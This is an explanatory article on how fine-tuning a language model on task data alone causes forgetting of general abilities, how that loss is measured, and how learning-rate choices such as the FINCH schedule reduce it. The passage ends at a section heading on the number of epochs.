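# Fine-tuning a language model on task data alone without losing its general abilities

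## What it means to fine-tune on task data alone

Fine-tuning means further training a language model that already has broad abilities, usually on a small set of examples from one task, such as answering questions about a company's products or writing in a language the model handles badly. This tends to improve the model at that task but make it worse at general knowledge or following instructions, even though the examples had nothing to do with either. Researchers call this loss forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when it is severe.

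Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give a typical case in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion weights that anyone can download, on facts about 200 fictional authors, from a dataset with 20 question-and-answer pairs per author. Accuracy on held-out multiple-choice questions about the authors rose from 53.5% to 83.5%. Scores fell by 19.6 points on MMLU, which tests knowledge and reasoning across many subjects, and by 9.4 points on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. The average over four general tests fell by 9.6 points. Alibaba, Qwen's developer, released the weights but not the original training text, so the obvious remedy of mixing some of that text back in is not available.

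Having only task data is normal when fine-tuning open-weight models. Bansal and Sanghavi (2026), in *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting*, describe developers as publishing the weights but not the training data or recipe, which they often don't even specify. Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues (2025), in *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting*, called this setting "data-oblivious". A plainer name is the task-data-only setting, in which one has the base model and the task data but no general data. The base model is the model as it stands before this round of fine-tuning, whether or not it already follows instructions. General data is broad text or instructions like those that gave the base model its abilities.

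### Loss, learning rate and drift

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The training loss for each prediction, called cross-entropy, is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. The loss is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero.

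Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) lowers this loss on the answers in the task data. With x for a prompt, y for its recorded answer and θ for the model's weights, the quantity to minimise is

$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{task}}\Big[-\sum_t \ln p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

Each training step computes the gradient of this loss on a small batch of examples and moves the weights a short distance in the opposite direction, with the learning rate setting how far.

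The KL divergence from a distribution p to a distribution q is the sum of p·ln(p/q) over all outcomes. It is zero when the two are equal and grows as q gives less probability to outcomes that are likely under p. Applied to the base and fine-tuned models' predictions on the same text, it measures drift, or how far fine-tuning has moved the predictions, so it is a natural candidate for predicting forgetting.

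### The term that training cannot compute

Someone who fine-tunes a model wants it to be good at the new task and as good as before at everything else. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation*, write this ideal as a sum of two losses:

$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + L_{\text{general}}(\theta)$$

The second term is the same cross-entropy loss on general data. Without that data the term can't be computed, so SFT minimises the first term alone. Two sets of weights with equal task loss are then equally good by the training objective, even if one has lost a fifth of its MMLU score.

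Having the base model in hand seems to offer a way around this. Bansal and Sanghavi start from a penalty on drift, with a coefficient λ for its strength and θ* for the base model's weights:

$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\theta^*}\,\|\,p_\theta)$$

Both models' probabilities are easy to compute for any one piece of text, but this KL divergence sums over every string the base model could produce, weighted by its probability, and that sum is too large to compute. It has to be estimated from a representative sample of text, which the task data is not. Marek, Cho and colleagues found in *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) that text generated by the base model itself can serve as this sample. Many older remedies fail because they also need more than the task data. Elastic weight consolidation, for instance, holds in place the weights that mattered most for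 old tasks, but it needs old data to estimate which ones those are.

Mixing in public text would no longer be fine-tuning on task data alone, and it protects general abilities less than it seems to. Chen and colleagues derive how large such a mixture must be to exercise every internal feature of the model at least once. The number of examples grows as one over the frequency of the rarest feature, so if the rarest features appeared only a handful of times in pretraining, the mixture has to be about as large as the pretraining corpus. Few people need every rare feature, so this is not a reason to avoid general data where it exists, but a few thousand general examples will not protect the rarest features.

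Even having both terms would not always be enough. Marek and colleagues trained a very small model, with six million weights, on 100 billion tokens, until it had no spare capacity. It could not reach a low loss on both English and Spanish at once, and learning more Spanish made its English worse even with a penalty on drift. Models with spare capacity learned Spanish with little or no harm to their English. People who download a model generally cannot tell how much spare capacity it has.

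### What the missing term costs in practice

Training on task data alone gives no signal when an old ability breaks. In Prashant and colleagues' experiments on the invented authors, three methods scored almost the same on the task but had very different effects on general abilities. Plain SFT reached 83.5% on the task, SFT with a penalty on distance from the base weights also reached 83.5%, and SFT with a different learning-rate schedule reached 83.3%. Their scores on the four general tests changed by an average of −9.6, −5.4 and +0.1 points, respectively.

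Without past data, one also has to guess how strong a safeguard should be. Any penalty on drift can only raise the lowest task loss that training can reach, so a search for the penalty weight λ that minimises training loss on the task will always return zero. *Relative Parameter Importance in Task-Agnostic Replay-Free Continual Learning* (2026) notes that without past data, one cannot directly observe how a setting affects the model's stability. *A continual learning survey* (2019) proposed a partial solution for image classifiers. The method first fine-tunes a copy with no safeguard to find the best accuracy on the new task. It then applies the safeguard at high strength and weakens it until accuracy comes within a chosen margin of that best. This requires only new-task data and finds the strongest protection that meets the margin, but it does not show whether that protection is too little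 or far more than necessary.

To decide when to stop training, practitioners usually save a copy of the model after each pass through the data (an epoch) and keep the copy that does best on the task. In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), which concerns fine-tuning models to act as agents, the loss on held-out examples was lowest after the first epoch in 10 of 11 runs, yet the copy with the best task success always came from epoch three or later. Choosing by task success therefore means training for longer, and nothing in the objective keeps the model close to its starting point. Those experiments did not measure forgetting, but *The Resolution Blind Spot* (2026) did, in a seven-billion-weight model trained with repeated rounds of SFT on textbook questions and answers. A score for how closely the model's answers matched the reference answers, character by character, rose from 0.292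 to 0.506, while accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 70.86% to between 67.1% and 68.4% in every run that went beyond one epoch. The version with the best character score lost the most accuracy. Some of the loss was in machine learning, the largest subject in the training set.

The restriction to task data applies only to training. MMLU, IFEval and many other benchmarks are public, so anybody can run them on the model before and after fine-tuning. The older literature on continual learning, where a network learns one task after another, usually forbids old data even for choosing settings, but someone with a downloaded model is under no such rule. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) found that learning rate and batch size could produce very different amounts of forgetting at similar gains on the new task, and it recommends considering both forgetting and task gains when choosing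 settings. If that holds up across more model families, some of the forgetting in earlier papers came from picking settings on the task score alone. Benchmarks cover only the abilities somebody thought to test, though, and they test a finished copy of the model, whereas training on general data would have corrected every step.

### Why narrow training reaches unrelated abilities

For the token that the training example demonstrates, the gradient of the loss with respect to its logit is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gives that token. A training step therefore pushes that logit up in proportion to 1 − p, and pushes every other token's logit down in proportion to that token's own probability. If the demonstrated token already had probability 0.9, its loss is about 0.11 and the push is 0.1. If it had probability 0.01, the loss is about 4.6 and the push is 0.99, nearly ten times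 as strong.

In an answer of 100 tokens, with 95 of the expected kind and five of the surprising kind, the five account for about 70% of the loss and, if the pushes are simply added up, about a third of the total push. A few unexpected or hard tokens drive much of the change. In the data on invented authors, the hard tokens are presumably the names, places and dates that the model is meant to learn, so giving such tokens less weight can protect the model but also stop it from learning.

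The push does not stay at the output. It travels back through the network and changes weights that also produce the model's predictions about chemistry and French grammar. Chen and colleagues, in November 2026, offered a detailed theory of how that turns into wrong answers. It starts from superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents far more features (a feature being something like "this is a date" or "this text is Python") than its internal vectors have dimensions. Each feature gets a direction, and since there are too many for all the directions to be at right angles, they overlap slightly. Reading off one feature therefore picks up a little of every other feature that is active at the same time:

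$$f_i \cdot h = a_i + \sum_{j\neq i} a_j\,(f_i \cdot f_j)$$

Here h is the internal vector, a_i is the strength of feature i, and f_i is its direction. The sum on the right is interference. It does little harm on broad text because each feature is rare. If two features each appear independently on one token in a thousand, they appear together on one in a million.

Narrow task data breaks this arrangement, because the same few features are active together nearly all the time. Interference among them then constantly adds to the loss, by an amount that grows with the square of their number. The theory predicts that training will remove this interference in the easiest way, by merging the features into one direction. Merging loses almost nothing on the task data, since no example requires telling the features apart, but it causes errors on general text. Say features a and b, originally almost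 at right angles, have merged into the direction halfway between them. An input that contains only a, at strength 1, comes out as a and b at strength one half each. Later layers now receive a signal for b, which was not in the text, and this shifts the final vector towards tokens that go with b. Where the correct token had only a narrow lead, another token overtakes it and the model gives a different answer.

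The explanation is coherent, but the evidence covers only its last step. Chen and colleagues derived the merging from an idealised picture of the weights, in which each feature has its own row, and did not look for merged features inside a real model. They counted flips, which are cases on 44 general benchmarks where a competing token ranked below the correct one in the base model and above it after fine-tuning. On Qwen2.5-7B, a model from 2024, a training loss they designed to prevent flips led to 26% to 35% fewer new flips than the average of other methods. The loss could have this effect whether or not merging causes flips. Their method also trains on general data, as did the plain baseline they compared it with, so someone who has only task data can't use it directly.

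In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) instead trace much of the forgetting to the output embeddings of tokens that never occur in the new training text. Output embeddings are the vectors, one per token, that the model multiplies with its final internal vector to get each token's logit. The gradient above makes this explanation plausible, since a token that no example demonstrates receives a small downward push at every position and never an upward one. A one-line change to the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven stable configurations, on models from 160 million to 12 billion weights. Editing the drifted vectors after training recovered less than 5%. The optimiser result is firmer evidence than a count of flips, because the researchers intervened at the suspected place and the forgetting shrank. The remaining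 forgetting, roughly a third to three fifths, must have other causes, and interference among internal features may well be one.

### Early history

*A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) credits Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen with the first formal description of forgetting, in 1989. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) recounts their experiment, in which a small network learned the 17 addition facts that involve a one, and then began on the 17 that involve a two. Within five learning trials, its accuracy on the ones had dropped from 100% to 20%. It was 1% after ten trials and zero by the fifteenth. McCloskey and Cohen blamed the single set of shared weights, which is also what lets networks generalise. Where old data exists, the usual remedy has been to mix earlier examples in with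 the new ones, which is called replay or, in French's paper, rehearsal. Every variant French reviewed made the forgetting less severe. *Learning without Forgetting* (Li and Hoiem, 2016) introduced an early method that used only new-task data, for image classifiers. Li and Hoiem recorded the original network's responses to the new task's images, then trained the network to keep giving those responses while it learned the new labels. When they trained a scene-recognition network to recognise bird species as well, its accuracy on scenes fell by 8.4 points with ordinary fine-tuning, 3.8 with their method, and 1.5 with joint training that included the old images. They chose the number of epochs based on the new task alone, and noted that this favoured the new task.

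## Measuring what the model has lost

Since the training loss does not register forgetting, the usual way to find it is to run the base model and the fine-tuned model through the same tests outside the task and compare the scores. *InstructReplay* (2026), which is about teaching a model new facts, uses a typical panel of five tests: IFEval for following instructions, MMLU for knowledge, MATH-500 for mathematics, BIG-Bench Hard for reasoning puzzles and HumanEval+ for writing code. Every model answers the same fixed questions. With G⁰ and G as the scores on test k before and after fine-tuning, forgetting is

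$$F=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\max(0,\;G_k^0-G_k)$$

and the largest single decline goes next to it. Counting only declines stops a gain on one test from cancelling a loss on another. It also turns noise into forgetting. If fine-tuning did no harm at all, but each measured difference had a random error of 3 points, F would still average about 1.2 points.

The panel has to cover skills that the model picked up late in its training. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models on documents with new knowledge. On a set of synthetic news passages, ordinary fine-tuning and its variants lowered IFEval scores by roughly 8 to 15 points, while scores on four tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. The more a score had risen between a model's pretrained and instruction-tuned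 versions, the more it fell after fine-tuning, with a correlation of about 0.9. A panel of knowledge quizzes would have missed nearly all of this loss. Many developers publish both versions of a model, so running the panel on both shows in advance which abilities are most at risk. A model that will call outside software also needs a tool-use test such as the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which checks whether the model picks the right function and arguments. The panel should also include tests of truthfulness and refusal.

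Both models need the same prompts and sampling settings, and the choice of prompt can change the result a great deal. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared general pretrained models with versions trained further on code. With a chat-style prompt, the code models seemed to have forgotten a lot, but most of the loss disappeared when the prompt included a few worked examples. The code models had often put the answer inside a block of code, where the scoring script could not find it. This loss still matters to someone who plans to use the model through a chat prompt, so it makes sense to run the panel twice, once with the prompt the model will see in use and once with worked examples. The difference between the two results is a rough estimate of how much of the loss comes from changes in the format of the answers.

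### How large a gap has to be

Suppose a coding test has 89 problems and the base model solves 59 of them, or 66%. The standard error of a pass rate p on n problems is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.66\times 0.34}{89}}\approx 0.05$$

or 5 points. If the fine-tuned model solves 56 or 57, its score is two or three points lower, which is less than one standard error and says very little. Had the two models taken separate sets of 89 problems, the standard error of the difference would be 7 points, and only a drop of about 14 would stand clearly outside chance.

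Giving both models the same problems makes the comparison more precise, because problems that both solve or both fail no longer add noise. If the fine-tuned model loses b problems and gains c, the standard error of the net change is about √(b+c) problems. Losing five and gaining three is a net loss of 2 with a standard error of 2.8, which could easily be chance. Losing eight and gaining none is stronger evidence of a real loss, because if losses and gains were equally likely, all eight changes would go the same way less than 1% of the time. Longer tests reduce the standard error slowly. At this pass rate, a standard error of one point takes about 2,200 problems.

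Repeated runs reduce other sources of error. Models usually sample their answers, so the same model scores differently from one run to the next, and averaging a few runs reduces this variation. Training is random too. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, trained the 1.7-billion-weight version of Qwen3 twice at each of five learning rates on a task of classifying opinions. At one rate, the average gain on the task was 3.3 points with a standard error of 5.1. This means one run lost almost two points and the other gained more than eight, so a single run could have shown either a loss or a gain.

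### What an average hides

In the same experiment, at a learning rate of 3e-6, the model lost an average of 3 points across four tests unrelated to the training, which would look tolerable on its own, but it lost 19.6 points on the worst of them.

Averages also hide losses within a single test. When Cho and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with four billion weights on 256 medical exam questions, its average accuracy on the four unrelated tests rose by 0.05 percentage points, but 3.56% of its answers had gone from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right. They therefore also report the share of originally correct answers that stay correct.

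Harmon and colleagues base their method on these flips. They argue that learning one fact, such as a president's name, does not make up for forgetting another. For each question, they record whether the model was right before and after training. They count a change from right to wrong as forgetting and a change from wrong to right as backward transfer, meaning improvement on old material.

On multiple-choice tests, some of these flips are just luck. Suppose a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among k options, and let a be its accuracy. Lucky guesses then make up (1−a)/(k−1) of all questions. A right-to-wrong flip happens by chance when the model guessed luckily before training and answers wrongly after it:

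$$F_{\text{chance}}=\frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}})$$

The expected number of lucky flips in the other direction is the same. Harmon and colleagues subtract it from both counts and set any negative result to zero. On a four-option test where accuracy goes from 70% to 68%, the formula gives 3.2%, so if 8% of the answers went from right to wrong, 4.8% count as forgetting. The formula treats the guesses before and after training as independent. A fine-tuned model is similar to its base model and probably repeats many of its guesses, so the correction is likely somewhat too large and the measured forgetting somewhat too low.

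They applied this to nearly 30 combinations of published models and training stages on 12 benchmarks. Most of the starting models date from 2024. These are the results for models with seven billion weights, as percentages of all questions after the chance correction:

| Training stage | Resulting model | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More pretraining, on code | Qwen2.5-Coder | 7.6 | 6.2 |
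| Instruction tuning of a pretrained model | Qwen2.5-Instruct | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| Reasoning training of a pretrained model | R1-Distill-Qwen | 8.7 | 14.3 |
| Small reasoning set, on an instruction-tuned model | s1.1 | 7.7 | 9.1 |
| Large mixed reasoning set, on an instruction-tuned model | OpenThinker3 | 8.4 | 9.7 |
| Large code reasoning set, on an instruction-tuned model | Nemotron Code Reasoning | 17.7 | 6.7 |

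The models in the first five rows each lost about one answer in twelve, but comparing average scores would show a small drop or a gain. Some of the measured loss is noise that the correction leaves in. Harmon and colleagues suspect that training barely changed INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-weight model, yet it still shows 1.3% of answers lost and 1.4% gained. Bigger models mostly lost less. For example, s1.1 lost 7.7% with seven billion weights and 3.9% with 32 billion. Losses also varied by subject. A reasoning model built on Llama 3.1 lost 29% on questions about sports and films but only 3.3% on mathematics.

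Harmon and colleagues conclude that forgetting in standard training pipelines is mostly low to moderate, well below what earlier research on continual learning had suggested. But developers with a lot of varied data built those pipelines, so the last row is the better guide for someone with a narrow dataset. Some of the loss in that row again comes from the format of the answers. The code reasoning models sometimes put their answer inside Python code, and a closely related model gave a number where the test required a letter.

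They also tested whether forgetting can be reduced by merging, which means averaging the weights of the model from before and after training and requires no data. It did not reliably help. One of the three models they tried improved slightly, and the code model got worse with even a small share of the earlier weights mixed in. When they merged OpenThinker3 with the model it came from, the result often repeated words without ever giving an answer. On between 26% and 34% of all questions, the merged model failed where the earlier model had answered correctly. They merged only two versions at a time, while earlier work often merged eight or more, and they suspect that their two sets of weights had moved unusually far apart.

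### CapTrack

All of these tests score right and wrong answers, but fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves when its answers are still right. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) sorts abilities into three groups. CAN is what the model can do under ideal prompting, such as knowledge, reasoning, and keeping its skills in other languages. WILL is what it does by default, such as how long its answers are and whether it attempts a vague request. HOW is how reliably it follows instructions, such as output formats, tool calls and commitments made earlier in a conversation. CapTrack tests these abilities with about 19,300 examples drawn from 28 existing benchmarks and reports averages of three evaluation runs.

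Changes are relative to the original model's score, so a 10% fall from a score of 50 is 5 points. Thede and colleagues call a fall of 1% to 5% minor, 5% to 10% moderate, 10% to 20% major, and more than 20% catastrophic.

Thede and colleagues' best case for a broad panel of tests is an 80-billion-weight Qwen3 model trained on legal data. It gained 0.4% on a harder version of MMLU and 0.7% on IFEval but lost 16.4% on tests in other languages. Across seven models, supervised training on 60,000 examples that combined general data with legal or medical data did the most harm. When prompts left something out, compliance fell by 54.9% in Google's Gemma models, which refused more often instead. Gemma's answers also became 39.3% shorter. Whether shorter answers are a loss depends on what the user wants, and Thede and colleagues acknowledge that some of these changes are trade-offs.

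They also tested whether general data prevents the damage by training the same medium-sized models on their legal mixture, about half of which was already general data, and on a sample of equal size from Tulu 3, a public collection of general instruction data. Tulu 3 gave no consistent advantage. Models trained on it forgot slightly more mathematics and reasoning and followed instructions slightly less well, but they coped better with rephrased questions and kept to output formats better. Removing the general part of the legal mixture also had mixed effects.

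This seems to conflict with the success of replay, but the two experiments use different kinds of text. Replay trains the model on what it already does. Tulu 3 contains answers from other sources, and training pulls the model towards them, which is probably why some abilities improved and others suffered. General data therefore does not always protect a model's general abilities.

### Drift on the task data as a warning signal

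A full panel takes time to run. A much cheaper signal is base KL, the average KL divergence from the base model's predictions to the fine-tuned model's, here measured on the task's own prompts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{task}}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta^*}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

One can estimate how far the fine-tuned model has diverged from the base model on the task by letting the base model answer some task prompts, running both models over those answers, and adding up the KL divergence at each token. This requires no general data and can be done during training. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proposed that this number predicts forgetting whatever the training method.

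One study compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model generates its own answers and training reinforces the correct ones. Much of its evidence comes from a small image network that could be trained hundreds of times. The researchers first trained the network to label handwritten digits as odd or even and to recognise clothing, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured what it forgot about clothing. Any odd label counted as correct for an odd digit, so the task had many equally good solutions. The runs covered RL and several sets of SFT labels at 15 learning rates. Across all the runs, forgetting followed a single curve when plotted against base KL, a measure of how far the fine-tuned model's outputs diverge from the original model's. The curve accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96).

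Other measures predicted forgetting less well on the same network. Measures of weight change had an R² between 0.34 and 0.58, and changes in the internal activations had an R² of about 0.5. KL in the opposite direction, from the fine-tuned model to the base model, came close at 0.93. Shenfeld and colleagues also calculated which correct labels were closest to the base network's own predictions, and SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than RL. This is stronger evidence than the curve because they changed the distance directly and forgetting changed with it.

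The fit is looser for language models. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 2024 model, on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks. R² was 0.71, and they attribute the remaining scatter to noise in estimating KL and accuracy. They do not know why drift on the new task should damage old abilities, and they did not test large models. Others have still adopted the idea quickly. *GFT* (2026), for example, uses average KL on the training data as a stand-in for forgetting, alongside a few benchmark scores.

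Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found a weaker link between base KL and forgetting. They trained models on three tasks with SFT and RL, estimated base KL from 100 examples, and found a correlation of 0.52 between it and the average drop on other tasks. RL had both the lowest KL and the least forgetting, as Shenfeld and colleagues would predict, but among the SFT runs a larger KL did not always mean more forgetting. Of the SFT runs trained on MMLU, one of a small Llama model had a KL of 48 and lost 29 points on other tasks, while another had a KL of 39 and lost 35.

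Part of the weakness comes from pooling the three tasks, whose KL values are on very different scales. RL runs on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, had KL values of 35 and 71 but lost less than a point elsewhere, while an SFT run on MMLU with a KL of only 3 lost 14 points. Calculated separately for each task from the same published figures, the correlation is about 0.75 for IFEval and 0.9 for MMLU and Countdown. However, each task has only six runs, and the gap between RL and SFT accounts for most of the correlation. Base KL seems good at distinguishing runs that do little damage from runs that do a lot on the same task. It is poor at ranking fairly similar SFT runs, which is what most people with only task data need to do.

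Dividing the KL by the number of tokens makes values easier to compare, because longer answers otherwise have larger totals. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports 48 fine-tuning settings, most of which gave a KL per token between 0.02 and 0.3. Beyond 0.3, the model's helpfulness score collapsed. A value above 0.3 is therefore a good reason to stop and check the model, at least for models like the Mistral model in that experiment. A lower value doesn't guarantee that the model has kept its general abilities, since its knowledge or coding ability can decline while its helpfulness score stays steady.

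### Small drift on the task, large drift elsewhere

Base KL on the task data only covers predictions on the task's text, and a weight change that barely affects those predictions can greatly affect others. Suppose the task data is all in English and fine-tuning lowers the logits of all Thai characters by 5. This exaggerates the small downward push that tokens absent from the training data receive at every step. On English text, the base model might give Thai characters a total probability of one in a hundred million, so the change adds about 0.00000004 to the KL per token, which is too small to notice. On a prompt where the base model was equally likely to begin its reply in Thai or in English, the probability of Thai falls from 50% to 0.7%, and the KL at that token is 1.8.

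Large drift on the task can be harmless. A model that learns new facts has to change its predictions about those facts, and the models trained with RL on Countdown drifted far without losing other abilities. In one experiment with agents, halving base KL did not improve retention.

Drift matters most on text like the model's earlier training data. Marek and colleagues point out that if a model's outputs on that data stay the same, its performance on any task that overlaps with the data should too. That data isn't available, but running the original and fine-tuned models over the questions in the test panel gives a base KL for each test. Base KL uses the probability of every token instead of just whether each answer is right, so it can detect drift before any answers change.

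## Setting the learning rate and the length of training

Lowering the learning rate is the easiest way to reduce forgetting, and it often removes most of it. In *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (2025), Lin, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned small instruction-tuned models on two tasks that open models do badly. In MedCalc, the model reads a patient note and calculates a clinical score, and the 10,100 training answers include worked reasoning. In ESCI, the model classifies a product as an exact match for a shopper's search, a substitute, a complement or irrelevant. They trained for 20 epochs with a batch size of 16 and kept the checkpoint that scored best on the task. They measured general ability by averaging scores on IFEval, GSM8K (school mathematics) and HumanEval (coding), leaving out any test on which the base model scored below 50%.

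On MedCalc, increasing the learning rate from 1e-6 to 5e-6 raised the average task accuracy of three models from 53.4% to 55.8% but lowered their average general score from 69.2% to 38.1%. One of the three, Gemma3-4B, lost 41 points of general ability and did slightly worse on the task. Many earlier studies that reported severe forgetting used rates of 5e-6 or 2e-5, so Lin and colleagues argue that the learning rate caused part of the forgetting.

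However, no single learning rate is always safe. For a coding model trained on 395,000 mathematics examples with a batch size of 128, 5e-6 gave the best trade-off between learning the task and keeping general abilities, while 5e-7 was too low to learn the task well. The best rate also depends on what the answers contain. When the ESCI answers contained only the label, 5e-6 did about as well as 1e-6, but when they also contained reasoning, 1e-6 was clearly better.

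High learning rates mainly lower scores on tests where the model has to write its answers. Lin and colleagues saw less damage on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense, and *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* found the same pattern, with most of the decline in instruction following, code, mathematics and safety. A search for a safe learning rate therefore needs at least one test with free-form answers.

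### Two bounds for small steps

Lin and colleagues also derived upper limits on the damage. They model a training step as moving each next-token prediction a fraction λ of the way, in log-probability, from the model's current prediction q towards the task data's distribution p:

$$\ln q_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)\ln q_t + \lambda \ln p - \psi$$

Here ψ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one, and a lower learning rate means a smaller λ. Let D be the rise in average loss on general text and G the required fall in average loss on the task. Then

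$$D \;\le\; k_1 G + k_2 G^2 \lambda$$

where k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and the data. For the same gain on the task, smaller steps give a lower limit on the damage. The limit never drops below k₁G, though, so some forgetting remains possible at any rate.

They then fix the tolerable damage at ε and ask how large a step can be. The answer is

$$\lambda_{\max} \propto \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{s}}$$

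where s is the average number of hard tokens in a training example. If labels alone have a quarter as many hard tokens as labels with reasoning, the safe step is twice as large, which fits the ESCI result.

Both limits assume that the base model already predicts general text well, that each step changes its predictions only slightly, that hard tokens make up a small share of the task data, and that learning these tokens barely disturbs predictions for the others. The limits depend heavily on the last assumption, because forgetting means disturbing other predictions.

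The total error from the step formula should fall as the steps get smaller, because the error in each step shrinks with the square of the step size, while the number of steps grows only in inverse proportion to it. Prashant and colleagues' objection that the formula is only an approximation, and that its errors add up over more steps, therefore seems too strong. A better reason for caution is that an upper limit on the damage can be far above the actual damage.

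### FINCH

The model fits the task data much worse at the start of training than at the end, but a constant learning rate doesn't adjust for this. Prashant and colleagues' own schedule, FINCH, lowers the rate while the loss is high and raises it as the loss falls. Training with FINCH reached 83.3% on the invented authors without lowering the average general score.

FINCH also rests on a bound. Let F be the rise in loss on old tasks caused by one training step, η the learning rate and L the average loss on the current batch. Then

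$$F \;\le\; C_1\,\eta\sqrt{L} + C_2\,\eta^2 L$$

for some constants C₁ and C₂. When η is small, the first part dominates, so the possible damage per step grows with the learning rate times the square root of the loss. The proof assumes that the inputs and weights stay within fixed limits and that the network's activation functions are smooth. It has three steps:

1. Under those assumptions, there is a ceiling on how fast the log-probability of any token can change as the weights change.
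2. One training step can therefore change the log-probability of any old text by at most a constant times the distance the weights move, plus a smaller term in the square of that distance. In plain gradient descent, this distance is the learning rate times the size of the gradient.
3. The gradient depends on the gap between the model's predictions and the training targets. Pinsker's inequality limits that gap to the square root of twice the KL divergence between them, and the KL divergence is never larger than the cross-entropy loss. The gradient is therefore at most a constant times √L, and putting this into step 2 gives the bound.

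To keep η√L constant, FINCH divides a base rate by the square root of the loss:

$$\eta_i = \min\!\left(\frac{\eta_{\text{base}}}{\sqrt{\bar L_i+\epsilon}},\; 5\times10^{-5}\right), \qquad \bar L_i = 0.9\,\bar L_{i-1} + 0.1\,L_i$$

The small number ϵ prevents division by zero, and the cap stops the rate from growing without limit as the loss approaches zero. The user finds the base rate by trying several values. With a base rate of 1e-5, a loss of 4 gives a rate of 5e-6 and a loss of 0.25 gives 2e-5. Below a loss of 0.04, the cap holds the rate at 5e-5.

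The moving average makes FINCH slow to react to a single hard batch. Suppose the average loss has settled at 0.25 and a batch arrives with a loss of 4. The average rises only to 0.625, so the rate falls from 2e-5 to about 1.3e-5, instead of the 5e-6 that the batch's own loss would give. For that batch η√L is 2.5 times its intended value, so the step is larger than the bound implies.

The proof also does not fully cover the experiments, which used AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models. AdamW divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its recent size, so the size of each update depends much less on the size of the gradient, and the third step of the proof no longer applies directly. This may also be why limiting the gradient directly helped so little. When Prashant and colleagues capped the gradient's norm at 0.01, Qwen3-4B still lost 8.3 points on the general tests, compared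 with 9.6 at the usual cap of 1. A cap of 0.001 cut task accuracy to 71.8%, and the model still lost 7.1 points on the general tests.

The case for FINCH is therefore mainly empirical. Prashant and colleagues tested it with Qwen3-4B and Llama-3-8B on the invented authors, chemistry questions and instructions in Galician. Summed over these six settings, the average loss on general tests was 61.9 points for ordinary SFT and 3.9 for FINCH. Gains on one test cancel losses on another in this sum, so FINCH looks somewhat safer than it is. For example, Qwen3-4B lost 5.1 points on MMLU after training on Galician with FINCH. They tested no model with more than eight billion weights.

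### Lower rates and more steps

A low learning rate on the usual schedule, which warms up briefly and then decays, did much worse than FINCH when the task consisted of new facts. On the task about invented authors, Qwen3-4B reached 65.8% with the low rate, against 83.5% with ordinary SFT. On chemistry it reached 56.7%, against 62.5%. Prashant and colleagues had chosen the highest rate that kept average forgetting below 2 points on their validation tests, so the low-rate runs show how much task performance is lost under such a limit.

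Some of the shortfall may come from stopping training too soon. Their runs lasted at most five epochs on about 3,600 examples, or roughly 1,100 steps with 16 examples per batch. Lin and colleagues' MedCalc runs had about 12,600 steps, and at a learning rate of 1e-6 their Gemma model did best on the task around epoch 12, after some 7,600 steps. These two experiments don't show whether the low rate would have caught up on the invented-author task with ten times as many steps.

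In theory, a lower learning rate with more steps should reduce forgetting, but only up to a point. Halving the rate and doubling the number of steps leaves the sum of η√L over training about the same if the loss follows a similar path, and only the smaller term in η² shrinks. Lin and colleagues' bound has the same structure, with one part that depends on the gain and another that shrinks with the step size. Neither bound guarantees that slower training will eliminate forgetting.

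*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* tested a small version of this trade on Qwen2.5-7B. A third epoch at a low learning rate improved the task score slightly, but it stayed below the score from two epochs at a higher rate. Smaller batches worked better. They give more steps in the same number of epochs, and they matched or improved the task score without extra forgetting as long as the rate was below the level where severe forgetting began.

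On some tasks, large gains still came with a loss of general ability. On questions from the American bar exam, SFT gained only 7.3 points when the researchers limited the average loss on general tests to 2 points. The setting with the best overall trade-off gained 23.3 points on the exam questions but lost an average of 9.9 on the general tests. For a task like this, tuning the learning rate is not enough, and the methods in the following sections are more useful.

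### How many epochs

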